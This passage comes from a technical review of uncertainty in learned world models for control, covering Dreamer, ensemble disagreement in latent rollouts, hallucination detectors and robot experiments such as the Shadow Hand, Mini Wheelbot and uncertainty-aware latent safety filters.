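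The proposed cause is the value function. Offline algorithms of this kind usually cut each rollout after a few steps and use the value function to estimate the reward from there on. With five-step rollouts from recorded states, the program may reach some states only at the end of a rollout. It uses the value network's estimates for these states as training targets for the states before them, but training never corrects the estimates themselves because no rollout continues from those states. The policy then learns to favour actions that lead to the most overestimated states, and the overestimates spread backwards to earlier states.

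This is the same kind of overconfidence in a different network. It makes the evidence from MOPO and its successors harder to interpret, because a penalty on uncertain transitions probably also lowers the value of many states at the edge of reach. Some of the benefit that researchers attributed to correcting the dynamics model may have come from this side effect. The problem could also help explain why longer rollouts improved results for Lu and colleagues, since fewer states appear only at the end of a longer rollout.

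The result does not show that errors in the dynamics model are harmless. The policies that Lu and colleagues replayed in the simulator had followed measurably wrong predictions. Chua and colleagues' planner sums predicted rewards over its horizon and has no value function, so states at the edge of reach cannot explain why its deterministic version performed worst. On Swimmer, the predicted return that rose while the real return fell was also a sum of rewards over the rollout.

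## Experiments on world models learned from images

The simulated controllers in the previous section received positions and velocities directly. A robot with a camera receives pixels, which include details a planner doesn't need, such as the pattern on the floor, and a single frame doesn't show velocity. A world model compresses the images received so far into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how those numbers will change. Training compares its predictions only with recorded data, so the equal-loss argument also applies here. But latent rollouts can go wrong without becoming unstable, which makes their errors harder to detect.

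### How Dreamer learns from images

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version of Dreamer, which *DiffDreamer* (2026), a recent paper on quadrotor control, still treats as the representative framework. Its world model is a recurrent state-space model (RSSM). The latent state consists of a memory $h_t$ and a random sample $z_t$ that describes the current image $x_t$:

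$$h_t=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1}),\qquad z_t\sim q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t),\qquad \hat z_t\sim p(\hat z_t\mid h_t).$$

For a filmed pendulum, $z_t$ might hold the angle in the current frame, while $h_t$ holds the velocity inferred from earlier frames. When an image is available, the encoder $q$ produces $z_t$. In an imagined rollout there is no image, so the dynamics predictor $p$ predicts $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone. Other parts of the model predict the reward and reconstruct the image from the latent state.

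The loss for the dynamics predictor is

$$L_{\text{dyn}}=\max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}\big[\,q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_t)\,\big]\big),$$

where the KL divergence measures how far the prediction is from the encoder's output. The target is therefore the output of another network. A similar term with a tenth of the weight trains the encoder to produce representations that are easy to predict. On an unfamiliar image the encoder can be wrong as well, and then even a perfect match between $p$ and $q$ says little about the real system.

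The distribution $p$ represents randomness in the next image. Hafner and colleagues mix 1% of a uniform distribution into it so that it never becomes deterministic, which keeps the loss stable. The 1% is the same at every input, so it doesn't indicate whether an input is far from the training data.

Dreamer also trains an actor (the policy) and a critic (the value function) on imagined rollouts. Each rollout starts from a recorded situation and lasts 16 steps. With Dreamer's discount factor of 0.997, a steady reward of 1 per step has a total value of 333, and the first 16 steps contribute about 16 of that. The critic estimates the other 95%. The agent therefore depends heavily on the critic, which Dreamer trains on recorded rewards as well as imagined rollouts.

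None of these losses contains a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Even so, Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer outperformed specialised methods on more than 150 tasks, using the same settings for all of them, and that it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data.

### Strong agents with weak world models

That success does not show that the world model is accurate. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, trained DreamerV3 and four other agents on the video game Pong, then froze each finished world model. They trained a new policy from scratch inside the frozen model and tested it in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21:

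| Agent | Original policy | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

The researchers trained each agent only once, so the exact scores could change with another random seed. The pattern is much broader than Pong, however. Across 26 Atari games, the new policies did worse than the originals in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM. (They left DIAMOND out of this test because of its computing cost.)

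When a model is frozen, no new data corrects the errors that a policy exploits, as in offline reinforcement learning. Lu, Xia and colleagues suggest that the original agents succeed because their models need to be accurate only near the current policy, where new recordings keep correcting them. To test this, they froze the models partway through training while the policies kept learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, and TWISTER declined slightly. Simulus did not decline and STORM showed no consistent trend, so constant correction is only part of the explanation.

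A model can also look better than it is when its own policy controls the rollout. With the original policies, the generated images were visually consistent. When an independently trained Pong player chose the actions, all five models made obvious mistakes. Balls disappeared or reversed direction in mid-air, and in one model the paddle stopped responding to the controls.

### When disagreement falls and error grows

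Several research groups have added ensembles to latent models to try to remedy this overconfidence. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues tested whether the ensemble's disagreement still tracks the model's error. They trained RSSMs from images on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, making a cheetah run, making a one-legged robot hop and making a two-legged walker run. They trained on each task with five random seeds, for a million environment steps per run.

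Alongside each world model, the researchers trained five extra networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. These networks served only to measure disagreement and did not affect the world model or its rollouts. The researchers also trained a decoder to convert latent states into physical ones, so they could run a rollout's actions in the simulator and measure how far the predicted body positions were from the true ones.

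In each run, the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement counted as familiar and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar. Ten rollouts of 50 steps started from each state. From familiar starts, disagreement stayed low while the position error grew. From unfamiliar starts, disagreement was high at first but quickly dropped to the level seen from familiar starts, and the position error also grew. Both the original Gaussian RSSM and the categorical version used in later versions of Dreamer showed this pattern.

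When the model received a real image before each one-step prediction, its error stayed low from familiar starting points and fell from unfamiliar ones, so the decoder's mistakes do not explain the growing error.

The model also consistently overestimated rewards when it predicted them without images. The researchers compared the model's predicted reward at each step with the simulator's reward for the same actions, using 1,000 random starts per run. The predictions were accurate when the model received a real image at every step.

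Part of the drop in disagreement may be a selection effect. If researchers pick the starting states with the highest disagreement, the next measurements will tend to be lower by chance. Selection cannot explain why errors grew without any rise in disagreement, since this also happened from familiar starting states. The 50-step rollouts are about three times as long as those DreamerV3 trains on, so the errors near the end are larger than its actor would normally encounter.

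### A familiar rollout of the wrong events

*Biased Dreams* attributes the fading disagreement to an attraction towards latent states that the training data covers well. To illustrate how this could work, suppose a real deviation from normal motion grows by 10% at each step, while the model halves it. After five steps, a deviation of 1 has grown to 1.61 in reality but shrunk to 0.03 in the model, an error of 1.58. If disagreement is proportional to the deviation in the model, it has fallen by 97%.

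To look for this attraction, the researchers projected the latent states of the best run for each task onto two dimensions and drew arrows showing the typical movement at each point. An RSSM rollout from an unfamiliar start soon joined the main flow of arrows. For comparison, they plotted an ensemble of networks that predicted the half-cheetah's physical state directly. Its rollout from an unfamiliar start became unstable.

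The paper describes this analysis as qualitative and its results as observations rather than definitive findings. The plots show selected rollouts, and a two-dimensional projection can make separate paths appear to merge. The two models also came from different versions of the cheetah task. The measured disagreement and error are stronger evidence, though they do not establish the mechanism. Attraction resembles the way image networks revert to a constant, except that an attracted rollout keeps moving and looks like normal behaviour.

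If rollouts return to familiar states, that would also explain the inflated rewards. A trained agent's recordings contain a lot of successful running, so these rollouts tend to show successful running, even if the same actions would make the real robot stumble.

Disagreement within an ensemble measures how well the data determines the next latent state given the current one, so it can be low even when the current latent state doesn't match reality. Suppose a filmed pendulum is really at 150°, but after two predicted steps the latent state is that of a pendulum at 20°. The recordings contain thousands of swings through 20°, so all five networks agree on what happens next. Their prediction is accurate for a pendulum at 20° but wrong by about 130° for the real one.

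The high disagreement at the start is still useful. A controller that ended the rollout there, as Frauenknecht and colleagues do with their thresholds, would never reach the misleading part. A running total of disagreement would also preserve the early warning. Neither approach would help with rollouts from familiar starts, where disagreement was low throughout. This is a problem for methods that treat low disagreement as a sign of reliability, including latent safety filters.

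Berger and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from how these models learn their latent states, and that better uncertainty estimates alone will not fix it. They propose changing the latent space or how the model learns it, but did not test this. For models pretrained on videos without action labels, *Learning to Be Uncertain* trains a probabilistic ensemble to predict frames at randomly chosen times ahead, aiming to make uncertainty grow with the prediction horizon.

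### Warning signals from inside one model

Researchers increasingly use the word "hallucination", borrowed from work on language models, for a predicted future that looks plausible but is false. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, looked for signs of it in a single model with 350 million parameters, based on the design of Dreamer 4, which uses a transformer instead of a recurrent network. They trained the model on 200 simulated control tasks and kept ten more for testing, for a total of 427 hours of video.

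Three kinds of hallucination occur in world models learned from images. The encoder and decoder may replace an unfamiliar scene with a familiar one, for example by drawing the walls of a maze from the training set. The dynamics model may ignore the action. A rollout may also diverge from the real events, as when a ball that has just scored in Pong jumps back into play.

Each kind has its own warning signal. The first comes from decoding a predicted latent state $\hat z$ into an image and encoding that image again:

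$$u_r=\|\hat z-\mathrm{Encode}(\mathrm{Decode}(\hat z))\| .$$

The first signal is how much a latent state changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. A state that does not correspond to any image the model can represent will change. The dynamics model refines random noise into a prediction over a few steps, and the second signal measures how much the prediction still changes in the later steps. The third is the variance among predictions that start from different noise. Hansen and Wang divide all three signals by the amount of motion in the scene, because fast scenes raise them even when the predictions are good.

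On about 9,000 unseen sequences from the training tasks, all three signals had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with rollout accuracy. The table shows how well they and some simpler measures identified the tasks where the model failed (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance):

| Measure | Model ignores actions | Rollout is no better than a still image |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder–decoder round trip | 0.887 | 0.919 |
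| Movement during refinement | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Variance across noise | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Scene motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of training frames | 0.596 | 0.534 |

Scene motion alone did almost as well as the three signals in the last column, probably because failure is defined by comparing the rollout with a repeat of the last image, which is hard to beat when the scene barely moves. All three signals involve dividing by scene motion, so part of their success, and perhaps part of the −0.80 correlation, comes from motion rather than from detecting gaps in what the model has learned. The results for ignored actions are better evidence because the signals clearly outperformed scene motion there.

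Hansen and Wang describe the variance across noise values as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. But the noise changes only which sample is drawn from one network's predicted distribution, so this variance is closer to the variance output of a probabilistic network. Ordinary training does not constrain that output on unfamiliar inputs.

### Better images and worse plans

Hansen and Wang also used the round-trip signal to collect data for the ten unseen tasks. A planner searched for action sequences with a high signal and carried them out, so that the new recordings covered situations the model handled badly. They then fine-tuned the model on these recordings and compared the result with other kinds of data. Each kind provided 50 episodes per task. Rollout accuracy is in decibels relative to repeating the last image, and choosing random actions gives a planning score of 0.118:

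| Fine-tuning data | Rollout accuracy | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| No movement | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Actions with a high signal | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert actions | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All combined | +4.0 | 0.390 |

The signal led to more useful data than random actions did, and planning performed nearly as well as it did with expert data. Each score averages only three episodes per task, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

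The second and third rows show that a low signal on test images does not guarantee that a planner can rely on the model. Fine-tuning on random actions made the predicted images far more accurate and reduced the round-trip signal from 3.77 to 1.20, but the planning score fell. The model had learned what the new tasks look like without seeing much of the behaviour that earns reward. These tests used the signal only to seek out unfamiliar situations, so they don't show whether a planner would do better by avoiding plans with a high signal.

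### Scoring predictions without error labels

*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate detector to find hallucinated predictions from DINO-WM, a frozen world model that represents an image as 196 tokens, one for each patch. The paper counts a prediction as hallucinated if the real system could not have reached the predicted state from the current state with the chosen action.

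The detector learns only from real transitions. It receives the current latent state and a noisy copy of the true next one, and learns the score, $s_\theta(\hat z_{t+1}\mid z_t)$, which is the direction back towards valid next states. A long score vector at a predicted latent state means the prediction is far from any reachable state, so the detector uses $\|s_\theta\|^2$ as its warning signal. The part of the vector for each token shows which patches look wrong, and a small step along the vector may correct them.

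On two navigation tasks, Wall and PointMaze, the detector scored 0.80 and 0.69 at separating bad predictions from good ones, while a simple Gaussian density model scored 0.65 and 0.63. The researchers labelled the half of the predictions with the larger errors as bad, so the test measures whether the detector can rank ordinary errors and does not specifically test impossible scenes. They report that the scores were stable when they moved the threshold.

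The detector located errors better in PointMaze than in Wall, with scores of 0.87 and 0.71, where random guessing gives 0.50. It still pointed to the wrong patches 17 steps into a rollout. In PointMaze, most of the error may be where the moving agent is, so a detector that always pointed to the agent might also do well.

One correction step reduced the error only slightly, by 6.4% in Wall and 3.0% in PointMaze. In Wall rollouts with a correction at every step, the reduction shrank from 8.2% at the first step to 3.5% at the ninth. Alrasheed and colleagues present this as a feasibility result and leave the corrections' effect on a controller to future work.

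The method relies on bad predictions looking different from valid next states, so it has difficulty when rollouts are drawn towards familiar states. Once a rollout has reached the wrong familiar state, each further transition can be plausible given the one before. The detector also does not take the action into account, so it cannot detect a prediction that would have been correct for a different action. Inferring the action from the predicted transition to catch these errors scored 0.49, no better than chance.

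### Calibrated video predictions

*World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used error labels instead. It added a small network, or probe, to a video model that predicts what a robot's camera will see after a sequence of actions. For each element of the predicted latent video, the probe outputs the probability $\hat q$ that the error is below a threshold. The label $y$ is 1 if the error, measured against the real video, is below the threshold and 0 otherwise. One version of the probe is trained to minimise $(\hat q-y)^2$. The training labels include both values because the video model makes errors on its training videos, whereas the labels for the pendulum model's hypothetical familiarity output were all the same.

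The reported calibration errors were low on test videos from Bridge, a dataset of real robot-arm recordings. But confidence correlated only weakly with the size of the error (−0.37 for a probe with one fixed threshold and −0.17 for one that accepts any threshold). The two results are compatible. If 90% of elements are accurate, a probe that outputs 90% for every element is perfectly calibrated, but its output does not distinguish accurate elements from inaccurate ones.

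The visual examples are more encouraging. In one predicted video, the robot picks up a carrot that was never there, and the probe marks the area around it as uncertain. Mei and colleagues recorded 50 trajectories on a physical robot arm with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, objects or grippers. The probe marked many of the visibly wrong areas in the example videos. However, Mei and colleagues state that their theoretical guarantee holds only within the training distribution. They did not test whether the confidence values improve control.

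### Larger models and broader data

Hafner and colleagues found that larger versions of Dreamer earned higher scores and needed less interaction with the environment. But these agents kept collecting data, so their scores do not show how larger models behave far from their training data. According to Mei and colleagues, current video models typically have billions of parameters and are still highly prone to hallucination. *World Models*, a broad survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), also lists compounding prediction errors among the field's persistent challenges.

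Hansen and Wang argue that the main cause is missing data rather than the model's size or design. Their best evidence concerns the tokenizer, the encoder and decoder that compress each image. Their own tokenizer, with 102 million parameters, reconstructed images with an accuracy of 38.3 decibels on its training tasks but only 17.3 on the unseen tasks. Wan 2.1, a tokenizer of similar size trained on vastly more data, reached about 36.5 on both, and its squared error on the unseen tasks was about 85 times smaller than theirs. The largest tokenizer in the comparison, with 323 million parameters, was less accurate than Wan 2.1 on both sets of tasks.

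Broad data therefore nearly closed the gap in reconstruction. Predicting dynamics is a different problem, because a network can compress an image of an unfamiliar machine without modeling how the machine moves. When Hansen and Wang sampled all 200 training tasks equally often, without adding data, the squared error of rollouts on those tasks fell by about 18%, but accuracy on the unseen tasks did not improve.

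The training loss can also cause errors, even in things the data covers. Lu, Xia and colleagues trained pairs of Pong models on the same 100,000 recorded steps and gave one model in each pair an extra loss for reconstructing the ball. For four of the five designs, policies trained on images from the model with the extra loss scored 5.8 to 12.0 points higher. The ball was in the recordings, but it covers so few pixels that the ordinary loss gave it little weight. The comparison somewhat favours the extra loss because the researchers chose its strength using the same test, and every policy still lost on average.

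More data can make unfamiliar situations familiar, and a robot that stays within them may not need a warning. Outside them, a broadly trained model's errors could be harder to detect, because its rollouts would have more familiar behaviour to drift into and it would render the wrong future more convincingly. This prediction follows from the attraction hypothesis, for which the evidence comes from small RSSMs with layers of 300 units. Hansen and Wang's model is much larger, but they too say it remains open whether their findings hold for models with billions of parameters or for data from real robots.

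## Experiments on physical robots

Single deterministic networks have controlled real robots successfully, although their output doesn't indicate when a prediction is a guess. In 2017, Williams and colleagues used one to plan for a small rally car, which Frauenknecht and colleagues cite as an example of a deterministic dynamics model. Nagabandi's early research applied the same approach to a legged millirobot, a small walking machine, and showed that minutes of random data were enough for real robots.

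### How a controller stays close to its data

Model predictive control limits how far a rollout can get from the recorded data. Suppose the pendulum is at 1 radian, the edge of its data, and moving outwards at 2 radians per second. Ignoring acceleration, a 0.2-second plan takes it to 1.4 radians, where the straight-line continuation is wrong by about a tenth. A one-second plan takes it to 3 radians, where the prediction is almost fourteen times too large. Frequent replanning also keeps errors from building up, and training on data from the task helps because the robot then mostly revisits states like those it recorded.

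The rally car's planner, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), has another feature that matters here. It averages the action sequences it has drawn instead of applying the best one. Nagabandi, Konoglie and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Dynamics Models for Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, use the same kind of update for a robot hand:

$$\mu_t=\frac{\sum_k e^{\gamma R_k}\,a_t^{(k)}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma R_j}} .$$

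$a_t^{(k)}$ is the action at step $t$ of sequence $k$, $R_k$ is the predicted reward of that sequence, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the average favours high rewards. With 700 equally good sequences and $\gamma=20$, a model error that raises one sequence's predicted reward by 0.1 gives it about 1% of the total weight, whereas a planner that picks the maximum would choose that sequence outright. If the error is 1, the sequence gets practically all the weight. Averaging therefore protects the robot from small errors but not from the large ones that occur far from the data.

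A successful run under these conditions shows that the network was accurate enough in the states the robot visited, but doesn't test its predictions anywhere else.

### A robot hand that could afford to fail

Nagabandi and colleagues used only real-world data to train a Shadow Hand, a robot hand with 24 joints, to rotate two Baoding balls around its palm without dropping them. The hand learned 90° turns in under two hours, succeeding about 100% of the time. It succeeded about 54% of the time on 180° turns, which require passing a ball from the little finger to the thumb.

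Their settings for this task are three networks, 700 action sequences and a horizon of seven steps (0.7 seconds). The networks are deterministic and differ in their starting parameters and the batches of data they train on. The planner averages the networks' predicted rewards and does not separately penalize disagreement between them.

The reward makes this average more cautious than it sounds. It subtracts five times the balls' distance from their targets, and 500 if a ball falls. If one network predicts a drop and the other two do not, the average falls by about 167. Optimistic predictions from the other two cannot offset this, because the reward never exceeds zero. In practice, one network predicting a drop is therefore enough to rule out a sequence, and the penalty is absent only when all three networks miss the drop.

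Dropped balls did no lasting harm. A ramp collected them, a second robot arm put them back, and the recorded failure became training data for the next model. A failure in a car or a drone can do lasting damage, which is one reason to be careful about extending the result to them.

Nagabandi and colleagues did not run the hardware experiment with just one network. They varied the number of networks only in simulation, where ensembles helped most early in training. They report that single models could overfit badly at that stage and behave in an overconfident, harmful way.

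In other simulations from the same paper, using an ensemble was not enough to learn the ball task. The probabilistic ensemble of Chua and colleagues, with its own planner, failed, as did a deterministic network with random shooting. The new method learned the task from 100,000 transitions, or 2.7 hours of data. Its planner's smoother action sequences and weighted averaging greatly improved performance, so much of the real hand's success came from the planner.

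### Rollouts that stop when information runs out

The Mini Wheelbot is a small unicycle robot that must balance while it drives. It has no direct way to steer, so it turns using gyroscopic effects and the contact between its wheel and the ground. According to *The Mini Wheelbot* (2025), classic linear control methods cannot produce these turns.

In *Learning to Race in Minutes*, Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (2026) trained the robot to race around a fixed track without a physics simulator. They began with one minute of data from a person driving the robot by joystick through an approximate MPC. A computing cluster then repeatedly trained an ensemble on the recordings, improved a policy on simulated rollouts from the ensemble, and sent the policy to the robot to collect more data.

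The rollouts come from a method called Infoprop, which estimates how much information about the real system each prediction loses. For one state component, let network $e$ of $E$ output the mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$. Infoprop combines these outputs, giving more weight to networks with smaller variances:

$$\bar\sigma^2=\Big(\frac1E\sum_e\frac1{\sigma_e^2}\Big)^{-1},\qquad \bar\mu=\bar\sigma^2\,\frac1E\sum_e\frac{\mu_e}{\sigma_e^2},\qquad \delta^2=\frac1E\sum_e(\mu_e-\bar\mu)^2 .$$

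The variance $\bar\sigma^2$ represents noise in the system, and $\delta^2$ represents disagreement. A sample from the ensemble contains both. Infoprop treats the disagreement as interference on a communication channel and estimates the real state behind the sample. The variance of that estimate is

$$v=\frac{\bar\sigma^2\,\delta^2}{\bar\sigma^2+\delta^2}.$$

If the networks agree exactly, $v$ is zero and the sample identifies one real state. The method measures the lost information as the entropy of the estimate, $\tfrac12\log(2\pi e\,v)$. The two thresholds for ending a rollout apply to this entropy: $\kappa_1$ limits a single step, and $\kappa_2$ limits the sum over all steps so far. (A narrow Gaussian has negative entropy, so the sum is meaningful only if an implementation measures entropy relative to some smallest step size.)

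Errors in the variance outputs can make this measure misleading. With a noise standard deviation of $\bar\sigma=0.05$, a familiar prediction with disagreement of 0.01 gives $\sqrt v=0.0098$, and an unfamiliar one with disagreement of 1.85 gives 0.050, so the rule correctly rates the unfamiliar prediction as less certain. But $v$ can never exceed $\bar\sigma^2$. If the variance outputs collapse away from the data and $\bar\sigma$ falls to 0.0025 for the unfamiliar prediction, its $\sqrt v$ is only 0.0025, and the rule would rate it as more certain than the familiar one.

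A lower bound on the variance, like the one Chua and colleagues used, would correct the order in this example. Frauenknecht and colleagues suggest another measure for the first threshold, the average divergence between each network's distribution and the ensemble's. This would also correct the order, because it stays high when the networks make narrow predictions centered on different values.

On the track, the Wheelbot completed its first lap after six minutes of real experience and reached its best performance after eleven:

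| | Joystick-driven approximate MPC | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed (m/s) | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Top speed (m/s) | 0.33 | 0.97 |

The policy also learned to take fast corners with controlled slipping, which is difficult to reproduce in a physics simulator. Its data therefore came to include behaviour absent from the initial minute of driving.

Frauenknecht and colleagues say this substantially outperformed a nonlinear MPC baseline. The speeds support that claim, but the baseline was a general driving controller that a person steered, and nobody had previously designed a controller for this task. The experiment was also a single training run on one track. Subhasish and colleagues don't report how often the robot crashed or how it would have learned without the stopping rule. The run is good evidence that the complete system works on difficult hardware, but it doesn't measure how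 much of the speed came from the uncertainty estimate.

### A simulated car that overturned

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2023) provide a cleaner test of acting on uncertainty in *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics*. Their quantitative driving results all come from simulators. They also ran the controller on real off-road vehicles, but they refer readers to a project page for those runs.

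The main simulation used a Land Rover Defender and an ensemble of five probabilistic networks. The car first collected its own data on flat ground. For the off-road test, the researchers added a map of the terrain's height to the networks' inputs. During training they filled this map with random heights, but the recorded motion came from flat ground, so the model could not have learned what a real bump does to the car.

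Every controller planned with the ensemble, but they differed in how they used the spread $U$ among its sampled predictions. The most successful approach added this cost to the ordinary driving cost:

$$1000\,U+10{,}000\cdot\mathbf 1\{U>0.15\}.$$

The second term is as large as the penalty for hitting the edge of the track. When the controller ignored $U$, the car drove over the bumps and eventually overturned. With only the first term, it took smoother ground in some places but still drove over the largest bump. With both terms, it slowed down and went around that bump. Its highest roll rate was then 1.56 radians per second, compared with 2.46 when the controller ignored uncertainty.

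The planners shared an ensemble, so better average predictions cannot explain the difference. However, the test covers only one simulated course, and the spread $U$ includes noise as well as disagreement among the ensemble's models. $U$ also does not estimate danger, so a harmless but unfamiliar surface could produce the same detour.

The distinction between noise and disagreement mattered for data collection. Kim and colleagues compared a car that steered toward high total spread, which includes noise, with one that steered toward high disagreement alone. The first car's driving model improved for about 100 rounds of data collection and then got worse, apparently because the car kept recording ordinary, noisy driving. The second car's model kept improving, and the car learned to drift around sharp corners.

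### Treating an unfamiliar prediction as a hazard

A safety filter checks each action before a robot carries it out and replaces any that seems unsafe with an action from a fallback policy. A latent safety filter learns both the check and the fallback policy inside a world model, which lets it work from camera images. It can approve a dangerous action if the world model wrongly predicts a safe outcome.

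*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) illustrates this with a model of a simulated car, trained on data in which the car never entered a certain obstacle. When the model predicted the result of driving into the obstacle, the car jumped to a safe position in the next predicted frame. That state resembled the training data, so a check on it alone would miss the problem.

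Their method therefore checks the transition. It attaches an ensemble to a single world model and measures the disagreement $u$ about the result of taking a given action in a given latent state. A state's safety margin is then

$$\tilde\ell=\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

where $\ell(z)$ is negative for failures the model recognises, $\epsilon$ is the highest acceptable disagreement and $\kappa$ is a positive scale factor. Too much disagreement counts as a failure in its own right.

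Apart from a discount factor used in training, the value of a state is the lowest margin the robot must pass through if it acts as safely as it can:

$$V(\tilde z)=\min\big\{\tilde\ell(\tilde z),\ \max_a V(\tilde z')\big\}.$$

If the margins along a rollout are 0.8, −0.2 and 0.9, the rollout's value is −0.2, the lowest of the three. An early low margin therefore still counts even if the later states look familiar. This matters because Berger and colleagues found that disagreement between the networks can fade during latent rollouts. On the robot, each check also starts from a new camera image. Neither using the lowest margin nor starting from a new image helps if the networks agree on a wrong prediction from the start.

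To set $\epsilon$ for the real robot, Seo and colleagues used 30 recordings that they had kept out of training. For each recording, they found the level that 90% of the steps stayed below, and they set $\epsilon$ to the 28th lowest of these levels. This guarantees at least a 90% probability that a new recording from the same distribution will have at least 90% of its steps below the threshold. The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data but does not ensure that the filter will detect an unfamiliar situation.

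The physical test used a Franka robot arm that had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The training data consisted of 480 successful attempts, 90 failures and 150 random movements that did not touch the tower. The researchers then replayed the actions from 50 attempts in which the tower had collapsed, with one of two filters switched on. The table also includes a simulated task in which an arm had to remove the middle block from a stack of three:

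| Filter | Real Jenga: failed | Simulated stack: failed | Simulated stack: not finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All, by selection | 41% | 1% |
| Ignores disagreement | 82% | 30% | 1% |
| Treats disagreement as a hazard | 8% | 20% | 8% |

On the real robot, this amounts to about 41 collapses versus 4, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The researchers had even given the filter that ignored disagreement a wider safety margin so it would intervene more readily. Both filters relied on predictions from a single world model, so the comparison is close to a hardware test of what a disagreement warning adds to such a model.

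However, the size of the effect depends on the test. The researchers chose action sequences that were already known to fail, and the replay could not adapt when a filter changed an action. They also measured collapses rather than completed moves. In the simulated task, some of the added safety came from leaving attempts unfinished. When a different policy chose the actions, the filter that used disagreement left 28% of attempts unfinished, compared with 7% for the filter that ignored it.

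Seo and colleagues attribute the Jenga collapses under the weaker filter to overoptimistic predictions about unfamiliar actions. Of the evidence here, these collapses come closest to physical failures traced to a model's extrapolation. The explanation fits the design of the test, but the model's measured error supports it less strongly, because the average loss was 33.2 with the weaker filter and 28.5 with the other, and the reported ranges overlap widely.

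In another simulation, the warning helped when the training data lacked examples of the hazard, but made no difference once the data covered it. Seo and colleagues trained filters for a car that had to avoid an obstacle, using 1,000 safe recordings and a varying number of random ones. With no random recordings, the filter that ignored disagreement classified states as safe or unsafe no better than chance (a balanced accuracy of 0.50), while the filter that used it as a warning scored 0.84. With 500 random recordings, some of which entered the obstacle, both scored 0.97.

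A fixed limit also worked better than a mild penalty, as it had for Kim and colleagues' car. On the simulated stack, a policy trained with a penalty on disagreement still failed in 63% of attempts. Adding the filter reduced the failure rate to 26% but left a third of the attempts unfinished.

If even the fallback action leads to too much disagreement, the robot can stop and ask for help. In demonstrations on the real arm, it continued when the target block changed to a colour the model could handle and stopped when the scene looked very different from the training images. The method needs this separate check because it assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state.

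More varied data can improve the filter itself. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2026) points out that a filter trained only on the actions of its safety policy gives inaccurate values for the actions a robot's ordinary policy proposes. Its remedy includes training on both kinds of action. It reports that, in simulation and on a real manipulation task, the resulting filter has twice the success rate of earlier filters that switch abruptly to a fallback.

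### Why direct comparisons are scarce

None of these hardware experiments replaces an ensemble with a single network while keeping the rest of the controller the same. Such a test would need many runs unless the effect were very large. If one controller failed in 20% of runs and the other in 10%, researchers would need about 200 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Fifty runs were enough in the Jenga test because its failure rates were much further apart. Every extra run takes time, and the controller that researchers expect to be worse may damage the robot.

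Published demonstrations also tend to feature controllers that worked, so they cannot be used to estimate how often single networks fail. When a failure is published, extrapolation may not be the cause, since a robot can also fall because of a late sensor reading, a worn motor or a poor reward function. To attribute the fall to extrapolation, an engineer would need the model's prediction for the chosen action, the outcome that followed, and evidence that the training data contained nothing similar.
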